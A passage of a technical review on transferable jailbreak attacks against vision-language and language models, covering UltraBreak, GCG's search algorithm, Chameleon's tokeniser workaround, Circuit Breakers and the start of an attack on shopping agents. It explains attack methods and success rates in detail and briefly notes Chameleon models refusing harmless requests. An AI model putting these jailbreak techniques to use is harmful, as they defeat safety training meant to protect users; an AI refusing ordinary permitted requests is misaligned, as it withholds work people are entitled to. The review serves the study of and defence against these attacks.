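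Cui and colleagues tested the image on five other open models. Its average success rate was 71% on SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 41% without an attack. On AdvBench, a set of more clearly harmful requests, it was 52%, compared with 6%. But UltraBreak also rewords each request to encourage the model to comply, which could account for some of the gain. The team measured the effect of the rewording alone on SafeBench for four of the models.

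| Target model | No attack | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 60.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 46.0% | 7.6% | 66.0% |

The image did not help on LLaVA-1.6, which complied with most requests anyway. On GLM-4.1V, adding the image to the reworded request raised the success rate by 58 percentage points. But the rewording alone had made that model much less compliant, so the rewording and image together raised the success rate by only 20 points over the original request.

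Qwen2.5-VL provides the clearest evidence of transfer, because the attack's success rate on AdvBench was only 0.4% with the rewording alone but 35.8% with the image. Qwen2.5-VL is the successor to the surrogate, so an image made on one generation of the model worked on the next. The higher rate depended on both the constraints on the image and the change to the loss. Removing the constraints reduced it to 2.3%, and returning to the usual loss reduced it to 2.9%.

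The judge was a HarmBench classifier, the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues had found unreliable. Cui and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a harmful reply is on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score on Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.02 to 0.27, so errors by the HarmBench classifier are unlikely to explain the result.

The attack was less effective on commercial models. On three small models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average success rate rose from 20% without the attack to 32% with it. The rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every rate on these two larger models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that the test used 50 requests. If so, the gain on GPT-5 amounts to one request.

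UltraBreak therefore shows that a jailbreak image made on one open model can work on others from different developers. It doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' finding about the standard loss, and it gives no evidence of transfer to the larger commercial models. Cui and colleagues suggest that their surrogate was too small, since transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate or a smaller target. But M-Attack fooled GPT-5 almost every time using only public image encoders, so an image made with small surrogates can still affect that model. The two attacks also have different goals, which probably matters too.

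### Later attacks and help from the target

*FORCE* (2025) gives a similar explanation to UltraBreak's. It describes jailbreak images as relying on features specific to one model and lying in sharp regions of the loss, where a small change makes the attack fail. The method searches for flatter regions, as CWA had done for attacks on classifiers. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used FORCE to make images on Qwen3-VL-8B. These images succeeded on 66% of requests on InternVL3.5 and 75% on Gemma 3, compared with about 5% on both models without an image.

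Their own attack did slightly better, with 70% and 79%. It first finds two jailbreak images for the same request. The loss rose sharply along a straight line between them, and only 12 of the 21 images sampled there worked. The team then optimised a curved path between the same two images, and all 21 images sampled along it worked. Jailbreak images therefore need not be isolated points, and the attack can search the path for images more likely to transfer.

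The attack chooses among them using two small classifiers for each target. One predicts whether the target will answer, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. Both are trained on the target's own replies to earlier images, so the attack isn't pure transfer. The success rate on InternVL3.5 fell from 70% to 39% without the first classifier and to 55% without the second.

The attack succeeded on 42% of requests on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is unclear how much the images contributed, because the comparison did not include the plain requests without an attack. On GPT-5.6, the rate was 21% for illegal activity, 60% for financial advice and 56% for legal opinion. Cui and colleagues had left topics like the last two out of SafeBench because it is debatable whether answering is harmful, so including them can inflate the success rate.

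Most of these tests also had an easier goal than Schaeffer and colleagues', because each image had to work for only one request. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made a universal image that succeeded on 34 of 40 new requests on the surrogate and 22 of 40 on InternVL3.5.

### Why a wrong description is an easier goal

An attacker can make a model misdescribe a picture by changing only the information that reaches the language model, which then describes what it receives as usual. A jailbreak image, however, has to change how the language model responds to a request. This depends on the connecting network and the language model as well as the encoder, so the surrogate and the target must match in more ways for the attack to transfer.

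In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind M-Attack, tested whether matching embeddings is enough for a jailbreak. They paired harmful requests with related pictures and altered the pictures using only a CLIP encoder. On MiniGPT-4, the success rate was 45.0% with unaltered pictures and 46.0% with random noise added. Altering the pictures to match the request's CLIP embedding lowered the rate to 18.2%. The full method, which also uses paraphrases of the request and tries to separate its meaning from other features, reached 60.0%, only 15 points above the unaltered pictures.

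Direct matching, which can make a model misdescribe a picture, therefore made this jailbreak less successful. The comparison is imperfect because the attack matched pictures to text, which in AttackVLM had transferred worse than matching them to another picture. It still shows why a jailbreak test needs a control without the perturbation, because models often comply with harmful requests without any attack, whereas they will almost never describe an unaltered photograph of a dog as a bridge.

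Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that a jailbreak also has to meet two conditions. The model must answer instead of refusing, and the answer must contain the harmful content. If an image prevents refusal 60% of the time and half of the resulting answers are harmful, the attack succeeds only 30% of the time. Li, Cao and colleagues measured such a gap with FigStep, which writes the harmful request in the picture. In one test on InstructBLIP, 68.5% of replies contained no standard refusal phrase, but a GPT-4 judge counted only 30.5% as successful jailbreaks.

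Safety training cannot explain Schaeffer and colleagues' results, although it could produce such a difference, since developers train models to refuse harmful requests but rarely to resist altered pictures. Their images failed to transfer even to models whose language models had no safety training, and the attacks took about as long on models with safety training as on those without. Safety training may still be a further obstacle on large commercial models.

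Optimising through a language model may also add to the difficulty. It seemed to weaken transfer in the Bard study even when the goal was a wrong description. An attacker who wants a wrong description can leave the language model out of the optimisation, but that is much harder for a jailbreak because an image encoder contains no information about which requests the target will refuse.

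## A text attack moved to vision-language models, and why some attacks transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues had expected transfer because of a text jailbreak made with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack algorithm for text-only models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, re-ran GCG on vision-language models from the Prismatic collection. The jailbreak images had failed to transfer between these models, but the new text jailbreaks transferred to many of them. Their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposes a theory to explain the difference.

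### How GCG searches for a text

GCG appends a short string of tokens, the suffix, to the unchanged request. The loss has the same form as for jailbreak images, a sum over the tokens of a chosen reply. Here that reply is only an opening in which the model agrees and repeats the request. Zou and colleagues include the repetition because a suffix optimised only for the word "sure" could succeed by making the model ignore the request and tell a joke.

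PGD can't run this search because it changes each value by a small amount, and a token such as "dog" can be replaced but not changed slightly. But a language model converts every token into an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that embedding. GCG uses this gradient to pick promising replacements, then tests them.

1. For every position in the suffix, estimate how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary took that position.
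2. Keep a list of the most promising tokens for each position.
3. Draw a random batch of single-token replacements from these lists.
4. Run the model on every suffix in the batch, keep the one with the lowest loss, and return to step 1.

The estimate in step 1 treats the loss as a straight line:

L(new token) ≈ L(old token) + g · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens, and g is the gradient at the old one. Suppose g is (−2, 1) and the old token lies at (0, 0). A candidate at (1, 0) has a predicted change of −2, and a candidate at (3, 3) has a predicted change of −3. GCG ranks the candidate at (3, 3) higher, although it is much further away and the straight-line estimate is less reliable there. The real loss might rise, which is why step 4 measures it.

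*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this ranking as a weakness because a token can score well just by being far away. Its method first keeps the candidates best aligned with the right direction, then considers distance. In one comparison, this change alone raised the success rate from 55% to 65%.

GCG resembles an older method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. GCG considers every position at once. When the goal was to make Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string, this change raised the success rate from 25% to 88%. The text attacks of mid-2023 had rarely worked on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues warned that those attacks might simply be searching poorly, and GCG's results soon confirmed this.

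To find a universal suffix, GCG adds a new request only once the suffix works on those already included. It can also optimise the suffix against several models at once.

### What transferred in 2023

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families and carried them over to commercial ones.

| Target model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
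|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, so it makes the attack look more effective than it is. For PaLM 2, the team also checked eight replies to each prompt. The middle column is a better measure of how well a single stored suffix transfers.

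Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT models were vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which would make it an unusually good surrogate. They also found that a longer search could make transfer worse. In one run, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then fell, while the loss on the open models levelled off. As with images matched to a sentence, a good score on the surrogates did not predict transfer.

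### GCG on sixteen vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues used 16 adapter-based models with safety-trained language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Each attack optimised one universal suffix on two models from the same family, using up to 25 harmful requests. The team tested the suffix on the other 14 models with new requests, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. A GPT-4.1-mini judge rated how helpful and harmful each reply was from 1 to 5, and the team subtracted the rating of the model's reply without the suffix.

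The same suffix could succeed on 100% of requests to one held-out model and on none to another. Suffixes tended to transfer better to models that had the same language model as those they were optimised on, but sharing an image encoder made little or no difference.

The encoder was almost certain to have no effect, because the team supplied no image, so neither the encoder nor the connecting network took part in producing the reply. They could affect it only indirectly, through the joint training that had adjusted the language model's weights. In effect, the experiment tested text attacks on a set of fine-tuned language models, some of which had the same origin. It did not test whether the suffixes would still work with an image in the prompt.

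Jailbreak images had failed to transfer even between models that shared a language model, so the contrast with text suffixes is still informative. The suffixes also seem to have done more than force a particular opening. Some suffixes that worked well on held-out models had a higher loss on the chosen reply than suffixes that failed, because the models complied in different words.

GCG's successors also work when re-run on a newer vision-language model. Xu and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly and succeeded on 95% of harmful requests with TAO-Attack and 90% with I-GCG, an earlier revision of GCG. As with FigStep, counting every reply without a standard refusal as a success inflates GCG's success rates. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 93.3% success rate on a small Qwen model by that count, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judges the replies.

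### Two networks that compute the same function

The theory in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* distinguishes attacks on the data a model receives from attacks on its internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from that data. Attacks on the data can transfer, but attacks on the representation do so only under extra conditions, such as when the models' representations are aligned.

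The derivation starts with network A, which turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and takes a weighted sum of it:

f_A(x) = w · φ(x)

Network B stores the same information differently. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel, so B gives the same output for every input:

f_B(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f_A(x)

Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally. Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation instead. A's output changes by w · δ, but B's changes by

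(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

For example, suppose A represents an input as two numbers, (a, b), and outputs a. B stores them in the opposite order, (b, a), and outputs the second one, so it also returns a. Adding (1, 0) to each representation raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

A single perturbation δ does equal harm to both networks if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. Gupta and colleagues state that equal harm requires wᵀQ = wᵀ, but that is the condition for equal harm from every possible δ. In the example, wᵀQ is (0, 1) and wᵀ is (1, 0), so the two differ, yet adding (1, 1) raises both outputs by 1. An attacker with access to both networks could find that perturbation. Equal harm isn't necessary either, since a smaller effect may be enough to change an answer.

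To estimate how often an attack on A would work on B by luck, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The attacker's best perturbation of a given length points in the direction of w. The transfer ratio, which is the effect on B divided by the effect on A, is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of itself. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle. R is positive half the time, averages zero, and has a typical size that depends on the number of dimensions H:

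average of |R| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) )

Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have representations of 4,096 dimensions. The average is then about 0.012, so the attack has roughly 1% of its original effect on B and is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. The probability of a larger ratio is at most

P( |R| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −(H − 1)t² / 2 )

For a ratio of 0.1 or more, the bound is 2 exp(−20.5), which is less than 3 in a billion. (The paper also describes the size of the harm as falling exponentially with the number of dimensions. By its own formula, only the chance of exceeding a fixed ratio does so. The average size falls with the square root, so quadrupling the dimensions halves it.)

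Input attacks transfer perfectly between A and B because the two are assumed to agree on every input, including altered ones. Real networks can agree on ordinary pictures but disagree on adversarial ones, even when they share a design and training method, as Mądry and colleagues' hardened classifiers did. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

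### Classifiers and soft prompts

The team first tested the theory on ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random seeds. Each labelled about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The first attack searched for a single change to the pixels of 20 pictures from one class that would make the classifier assign them to another chosen class. The second attack added its perturbation to the network's internal values at one layer instead. The team optimised each attack on one, three, five or seven classifiers and then tested it on others.

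The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the new classifiers, or slightly less well. The internal perturbations worked on the attacked classifiers but rarely on others, even when the search had used seven classifiers. Those added at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations had diverged least there.

This result was likely because a unit that responds to edges in one network may respond to a colour in another, so the same list of internal changes doesn't mean the same thing in both. The pixel attack may also have had an easier task than usual. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, its smallest budget of 0.25 is about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale. That is four times M-Attack's budget and leaves room for visible features of the other class.

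For language models, the team used soft prompts, which are vectors inserted where word embeddings would normally go. They need not correspond to any words. The team optimised 80 of these vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then inserted the same vectors into other models with embeddings of the same length. They ran the attack five times on each of eight models. The soft prompts had almost no effect on models other than the one attacked. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because success on the attacked model also varied greatly between runs, and a soft prompt that fails on the model it was optimised for can't show much about transfer.

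A follow-up experiment is more convincing. The team made 13 versions of a single 3-billion-parameter Llama model by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at intervals. Soft prompts regularly transferred between these versions, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Both experiments used the same type of attack, so the prompts probably transferred better here because the models were more closely related.

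Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), ignores rotations. It was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independently developed models. Taken at face value, such models arrange texts in much the same pattern but in rotated spaces, which is the case the theory describes. (The formula in the paper omits the usual centring step, though, and without it CKA can approach 1 merely because each model's representations share a large common component.)

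### Is an image data or a representation?

The theory can explain why jailbreak images failed to transfer only if an image counts as a change to the representation, and this is the weakest step in the argument. Gupta and colleagues defend it by arguing that text is the real data of a vision-language model, and that visual input acts on the language model more like an implant in a human brain.

In the paper's own derivation, changing the pixels has a different effect from changing the representation. If an altered picture shifts A's representation by Δ, it shifts B's by Q⁻¹Δ, because B computes its own representation of the picture. The effect on B's output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹Δ) = w · Δ, the same as on A. The same image would therefore jailbreak two vision-language models that differed only by Q. The classifier experiment also treats pixels as data.

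Each language model splits a text suffix into its own tokens and looks up its own embeddings, so the same string becomes different vectors in different models. The target model similarly converts an image through its own encoder and connecting network. Soft prompts bypass this conversion, so their transfer depends on aligned representations between models.

A rotated representation therefore can't explain the failures, so the models must have responded to the altered pictures in truly different ways. In their last experiment, the team took the vectors that the connecting network produced for an image and optimised a perturbation of those vectors using only the language model. The jailbreak transferred when they gave the perturbed vectors to other models. This suggests that the language models responded similarly to the same vectors, and that the image attacks failed to transfer because each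 model turned pixels into vectors differently.

This narrower explanation also fits the images that fool commercial models. M-Attack compares two pictures within each surrogate's embedding space, and cosine similarity stays the same when that space is rotated. A target encoder that matched a surrogate in everything but rotation would give the two pictures the same similarity score. For the attack to transfer, the encoders must respond alike, but their coordinates can differ.

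If images counted as representation attacks, M-Attack's 98% success rate on GPT-5 would imply that GPT-5's representations were aligned with those of public encoders. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they are, so the exception for aligned models makes the theory hard to test on closed models.

Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation in an appendix. They note that images reported to transfer contained meaningful content such as written words, provoked toxic text in general, or were not universal. Their own goal was harder because one image had to override refusals for many requests. However, Cui and colleagues' universal UltraBreak image had the same goal and transferred to several open models. Its text-like patterns might count as meaningful content, so such content could still help explain why some images transfer.

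### Text attacks depend on representations too

Text attacks count as data attacks under the theory, but how well they transfer also varies with how similar the models' representations are. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models using 33 kinds of text jailbreak and 313 harmful requests. They measured similarity by comparing which of 10,000 harmless prompts had nearby representations in each model. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models.

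Their similarity measure is unaffected by rotation, so very similar pairs come closest to the theory's networks A and B, which compute the same function in different coordinates. The finding supports the theory in that respect, and also shows that sharing an input format doesn't ensure transfer.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately increased the similarity. They trained one model on another's replies to harmless instructions, mixed with some of the first model's own refusals. Attacks optimised on the retrained model transferred better to the model it had imitated. This directly supports Zou and colleagues' suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT.

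Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG 10,000 times on each of four models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama, which was harder to jailbreak.

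They also found that the most transferable suffixes pushed a request's representation strongly in the direction opposite to refusal. The refusal direction is a model's average internal activity on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, and adding it to a harmless request's activity makes the model refuse. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

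### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

Suffixes like those from 2023 mostly fail on newer closed models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna succeeded on 30% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, none on GPT-4 Turbo, 4% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and none on Gemini 2 Flash. Their own attack reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but at most 8% on the other three.

*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, May 2026) compared attacks on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The comparison included GCG-T, the version of GCG meant for transfer, and PAIR and TAP, which use one language model to write prompts and refine them from the target's replies. It also included the paper's own methods, SRA and SRA+, which search for short, natural-sounding additions to the request.

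| Attack | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 16.33% | 0% |
| GCG-T | 31.33% | 0% |
| PAIR | 41.00% | 0% |
| TAP | 43.33% | 0% |
| SRA | 44.33% | 1.67% |
| SRA+ | 46.67% | 18.67% |

GPT-4.1 complied with 16.33% of the plain requests, so GCG-T added only 15 percentage points. These rates all fit a test of 300 requests, which would make SRA's lead over TAP on GPT-4.1 just three requests. (The full table also gives 22.87% for a method called ZS, which isn't a whole number of successes out of 300. It may be a misprint for 22.67%, or an average over several prompts per request.)

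The fall from 31% to 0% applies to the whole service, so it is uncertain how much of it is due to GPT-5 itself. Lian and colleagues explain the low rates on GPT-5 mainly by a separate content filter, which they believe blocked harmful replies after the model had begun to write them. But according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the block. If so, GPT-5 may never have processed some of the prompts. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the same filter was active for GPT-4.1.

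GCG suffixes optimised on small open models also failed to transfer to GPT-5 in a test with a different goal. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hid instructions in emails and other content that an AI agent would read, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. TAP, which they re-ran using GPT-5's own replies, succeeded in about 5% of attempts.

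## Chameleon, a model that turns images into discrete tokens

Chameleon turns images into discrete tokens, so PGD has the same difficulty with images as with text. In October 2024, Rando and colleagues showed that an image attack can still run on Chameleon if a continuous approximation replaces the tokeniser during the search. But the resulting images worked less well or not at all once the real tokeniser was restored.

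### From image patch to codebook entry

Chameleon's tokeniser compares each vector from its encoder, roughly one per image patch, with a fixed list of reference vectors, the codebook, and keeps only the number of the nearest entry. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, write this choice as

q = argminₖ ‖ h − eₖ ‖

where h is the vector for one patch, eₖ is the k-th codebook entry and q is the resulting token. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon's design, gives the sizes. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, or about one for every 16-by-16 patch, and the codebook has 8,192 entries.

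The encoder has an ordinary gradient, but choosing the nearest codebook entry does not. All vectors closest to the same entry form a cell and become the same token, so the gradient is zero inside a cell and undefined at its boundary. PGD therefore cannot run on Chameleon without a workaround.

### Replacing the tokeniser during the search

The remedy comes from attacks on image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven mainly deprived the attacker of a useful gradient. One of these, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers had measured 50% accuracy under attack at a budget of about 8. Athalye and his co-authors used the real encoding in the forward pass but a smooth approximation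 to compute the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

A two-entry codebook shows when this kind of approximation helps. Suppose the encoder turns a patch into a single number h, the entries are 0 and 1, and the attacker wants the language model to receive the highest possible number. The patch starts at h = 0.2, which the tokeniser rounds to 0. The approximation passes h on without rounding, so the gradient is 1 and the search raises h.

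If the attacker can raise h only to 0.4, the attack seems to make progress, but the real tokeniser still outputs 0. If h reaches 0.6, the real tokeniser outputs 1, and the attack works better than the approximation predicted.

The search can also fail by finding a number the real model never receives. Suppose the attacker's score is 4v(1 − v), where v is the number passed to the language model. The score is highest at v = 0.5, so a search through the approximation stops there and appears to have succeeded. But the real tokeniser can output only 0 or 1, and both score zero. Using the real tokeniser in the forward direction, as Athalye and colleagues did, would at least reveal the failure during the search. They found that using the approximation in both directions worked far less well on some defences and not at all on others.

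Rando and colleagues used their approximation, a small network they call a tokenizer shortcut, in both the forward and backward passes. It takes the encoder's vectors before rounding. The embedding version converts each vector directly into a token embedding for the language model. The mixture version estimates the probability of each token and passes on the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

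The mixture version learned to predict the right token so confidently that the other tokens received almost no gradient, so the team divided its raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities. With two tokens whose scores differ by 4, the more likely one has a probability of 0.98. Dividing the scores by 4 reduces this to 0.73 and makes the gradient nearly three times as large. But a flatter mixture is also less like any single token. As the team raised the temperature, the success rate rose from 12.9% to 71.3%, then fell to 25.6%.

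### What the images did to Chameleon

The team attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon with full access to its weights. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and set aside 20 for optimising universal images. The table shows the results on the other 80 when each request had its own image or GCG text.

| Attack | With the approximation | With the real tokeniser |
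|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.5% |
| Image, embedding version | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, mixture version | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG text | – | 63.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 72.5% is for a single universal image that succeeded on 58 of the 80 test requests. The team optimised it on ten of the reserved requests using the embedding version. They almost certainly used the approximation in this test too, since images made with the embedding version had failed completely without it. The best universal image from the mixture version reached 53.8%, and the best universal GCG text reached 50.0%.

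Rando and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreak images outperform text attacks holds only when Chameleon's tokeniser has been replaced. Attackers can replace it if they run the model on their own computer, but images sent to someone else's copy must pass through the real tokeniser. In that setting, the text attack GCG did better than the images, with 63.8% against 47.5%.

The two-entry example suggests that the embedding version probably failed because the search found vectors that the language model responds to but that no token produces. Too small a change is an unlikely explanation, because these images had no limit on perturbation size and the search could move the encoder's vectors a long way. The mixture version can only average the embeddings of real tokens, so rounding changes its output less.

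The image attack took less compute than GCG. Both needed about 100 steps per success, but each step of the image attack runs the model forwards and backwards once and can change all 1,024 image tokens. GCG tests 512 candidate texts per step and changes one of the text's 20 tokens. Counting a backward pass as three forward passes, the team estimates 400,000 token operations for an image and 1,060,000 for a text, about 2.7 times as many, which they round to three. They seem to count ten times too many backward operations for GCG, but correcting this lowers its total by only 5%. The estimate leaves out the tokens of the request and the reply, which GCG has to process again for many of its candidates, so the real difference is probably larger.

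The wording of the target reply mattered more than the choice between the two versions. When the target was only the word "sure", at most 18.8% of attacks succeeded. The success rates of about 70% came from targeting a longer opening that also mentioned the request.

### The same images on other models

None of the images worked on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. On a version of LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model, they succeeded on 8 of 80 requests (10.0%), compared with 7 (8.8%) without an attack. The best GCG text succeeded on 41.3% of requests on LLaVA and 6.3% on the larger Chameleon.

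These results fit the poor transfer of jailbreak images between adapter-based models, but they are weaker evidence than they look. The images from the embedding version had not worked even on the smaller Chameleon with its real tokeniser, so there was little reason to expect them to work elsewhere. Only the images from the mixture version are a real test of transfer. The larger Chameleon is also a difficult target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack. The team found that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too.

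### A defence trained only on text

Rando and colleagues also attacked a Chameleon protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. It retrains the model so that its internal representations change when it produces harmful text but stay the same otherwise. If r is the original model's representation of a text and r′ is the retrained model's, the training minimises

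harmful text: max( 0, cos(r, r′) )

harmless text: ‖ r − r′ ‖

The first term is zero once the two representations are at right angles, and this separation interrupts the process that would have produced the harmful reply. The training examples are mostly harmful replies, not attacks, so the defence does not depend on recognising a particular attack.

The Circuit Breakers training for Chameleon used only text. The team then re-ran their attacks on the protected model, using the approximation for the images. The success rate for images made for a single request fell from 71.3% to 0.0% with the mixture version and from 70.0% to 3.8% with the embedding version. GCG's success rate fell from 63.8% to 10.0%. Universal images succeeded slightly more often, but none exceeded 10.0%.

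This suggests that the defence acts after image and text tokens enter the same layers, when it makes little difference whether a picture or a suffix is pushing the model towards a harmful reply. Another of the team's attacks supports this explanation. It subtracts the refusal direction from the model's internal activity, without using an adversarial input. It succeeded on up to 81.3% of requests on the ordinary model but at most 5.0% on the protected one.

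Text-only training, such as unlearning, which trains a model to stop giving certain replies, can also affect how adapter-based models respond to images. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning on text alone reduced the success rate of both text-only and text-and-image attacks to less than 8%. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured a rate as low as 0.4% on harmful images after text-only unlearning, but writing the harmful request in the picture recovered up to 58–69% of the suppressed behaviour. A text-trained defence may therefore work on one kind of image and fail on another.

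The low rates on the protected Chameleon could also mean that the attacks were too weak. Zou, Phan and colleagues tested two protected language models by optimising their input vectors and reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) raised both to 100% by changing the optimiser and the starting point and by sampling several replies per attack. An attacker who can change these vectors directly has more freedom than one who can only change an image, but the embedding version of Rando and colleagues' attack works on the same kind of vectors, and they did not try similar improvements.

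### Later models with discrete image tokens

Later work suggests that discrete tokens only delay gradient attacks. In February 2026, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked several image tokenisers and the models built on them, including UniTok-MLLM, which combines the UniTok tokeniser with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures fell from 66.9% to 10.0% at a perturbation budget of 2 and to 6.4% at a budget of 4. These budgets allow only very small changes to an image, whereas the jailbreak images used against Chameleon could look like anything.

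They also showed that an attacker can avoid the problem of the missing gradient by applying the objective from the Bard study to the encoder's vectors before they are rounded. This needs neither the codebook nor the language model. To make the attack targeted, they moved the vectors towards those of another picture. In one example, UniTok-MLLM then described a still life of fruit as a Samoyed dog resting among autumn leaves.

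Rounding did not absorb such small changes. On two models using another tokeniser, TiTok, even failed attacks changed 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens on average. To succeed, an attack must therefore produce tokens that also mean something different to the model. Retraining UniTok's encoder on adversarial inputs raised UniTok-MLLM's accuracy at a budget of 4 from 6.4% to as much as 40.0%, so most of that robustness came from the training and very little from the discrete tokens.

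*Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind M-Attack-V2) makes the strongest claim for discrete tokens as a defence. The team added codebooks to a LLaVA-like model, and it resisted every image made with one gradient-based jailbreak attack, even when the attacker could change the pixels without limit. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 resisted only 26.2% of the unlimited attacks. During an attack on the new model, the loss stopped falling after about 250 steps, which the team attributes to the codebooks blocking the gradient.

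They report no attack that avoids that obstacle, although their own training method uses an approximate gradient through the codebooks. If an unlimited attack failed on a classifier, that would suggest a faulty search, but a jailbreak image may not exist for every model, so the same failure is harder to interpret here. The model also resisted 96.6% of FigStep's images, which contain written requests and need no gradient, so some of its resistance must have another cause, such as its filter for harmful pictures or the loss of detail in rounding.

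Other models that both understand and generate images don't rely on discrete tokens to read them. The image encoder in DeepSeek's Janus-Pro produces continuous output, so Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek on a Trip*, could match a picture's average embedding to that of a target without any approximation. They made the model report things not in the original picture in up to 98.0% of cases. Images made on the 7-billion-parameter version had little effect on the 1-billion-parameter one. On everyday photographs, they lowered a score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.68 to 0.42 on the larger model, but only from 0.47 to 0.42 on the smaller. *The Plot Twist* (2025) lists two more such models: BLIP3-o, which works with CLIP features, and Show-o2, which uses a variational autoencoder (a network that normally compresses images into continuous values).

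Rando and colleagues also cite GPT-4o and Gemini as part of a shift towards token-fusion designs. How these closed models convert images is not public. M-Attack fooled GPT-4o using only the gradients of public encoders, so it would have worked even if GPT-4o's image conversion had no gradient.

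## How much transfer depends on the image encoder

Attacks such as M-Attack depend on surrogate models that respond to an altered image much as the target does. Several studies have measured how much the success rate drops when the surrogate and target have different image encoders, and how much adding surrogates offsets that drop.

### A shopping agent that picks the expensive product

Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, attacked AI agents that shop by looking at screenshots. Each of their 200 scenarios imitates a page from Amazon, eBay or Taobao and contains a cheap product ($10 to $50) and an expensive one ($200 to $2,000). The user asks for the cheapest item, and the agent answers with the point on the screen it would click. The attack, PriceBlind, succeeds if the agent picks the expensive product. With unaltered pictures, agents picked the expensive product about 4%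 of the time.

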